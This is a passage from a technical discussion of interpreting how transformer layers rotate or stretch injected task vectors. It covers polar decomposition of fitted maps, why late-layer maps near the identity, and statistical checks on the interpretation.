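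Early task vectors therefore probably do turn towards the labels, at least for SST-2. This doesn't show that the layers rotate other vectors the same way, or that Q describes their effect in the thousands of dimensions the probes didn't cover.

### Why late maps approach the identity

The rising cosine between τ and Qτ is weaker evidence about task vectors, because the residual stream would produce a similar trend without any task. A vector has less opportunity to rotate when it has fewer layers left to pass through. If it is injected after the last layer, its map is the identity and the cosine is 1.

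Suppose each remaining layer adds a component that is 0.3 times as long as the current change and perpendicular to everything before it. In a 32-layer model, the final change then has a cosine of 0.36 with a vector injected at layer 8, 0.71 with one injected at layer 24 and 0.96 with one injected at layer 31. The added components could point in any perpendicular direction, so this trend does not depend on sentiment or labels. Running the same analysis on random vectors, or on an untrained model, would show how much of the measured trend is specific to task vectors.

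A high cosine between τ and Qτ also doesn't establish that late layers mostly lengthen the vector, because S can turn a vector too, as the two-dimensional example showed, and the cosine doesn't measure length. The cosine between τ and Aτ measures the total turn directly, and the ratio of their lengths measures the change in length. If the experimenter records the final state after the model's last normalisation, the stretch will include that rescaling.

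### Checks on the interpretation

The simplest check is to refit the map with new noise and a new starting matrix, then compare Qτ between fits, and to do the same for a random vector in place of τ. If Qτ is similar across fits but the rotated random vector is not, the finding about rotation applies only to τ.

Exact derivatives provide a check that needs no fit. The average first-order response to τ should point in nearly the same direction as Aτ, unless curvature matters at the full length of τ. The experimenter can also compute and decompose the full average Jacobian, which tests every dimension but takes far more computation. Even then, averaging can hide rotations on individual prompts, as in the earlier example with rotations of 60° and −60°.

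Any claim about Q should be reported with the singular values. Comparing them with the singular values of a map fitted to shuffled pairs would indicate how many directions are distinguishable from noise. The experimenter can then rebuild Q from only those directions and check whether the gain in task alignment remains.

None of these checks shows that a rotation describes the layers well, because every square matrix has a polar decomposition, even one of random numbers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) uses a method that could show that a rotation describes them poorly. It fits a series of increasingly flexible transformations: a constant shift, a rotation with one overall scale, a rotation with a separate scale for each axis, a general linear map and a nonlinear map. At each step, it records how much more variance the new transformation explains.

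For a transport map, the experimenter could run this comparison on held-out isotropic probes rather than probes centred on τ, because a constant shift already explains about 80% of the response to the latter. If a rotation with a single scale factor predicted the responses to the isotropic probes almost as well as a general linear map, that would be evidence that the layers rotate what passes through them.
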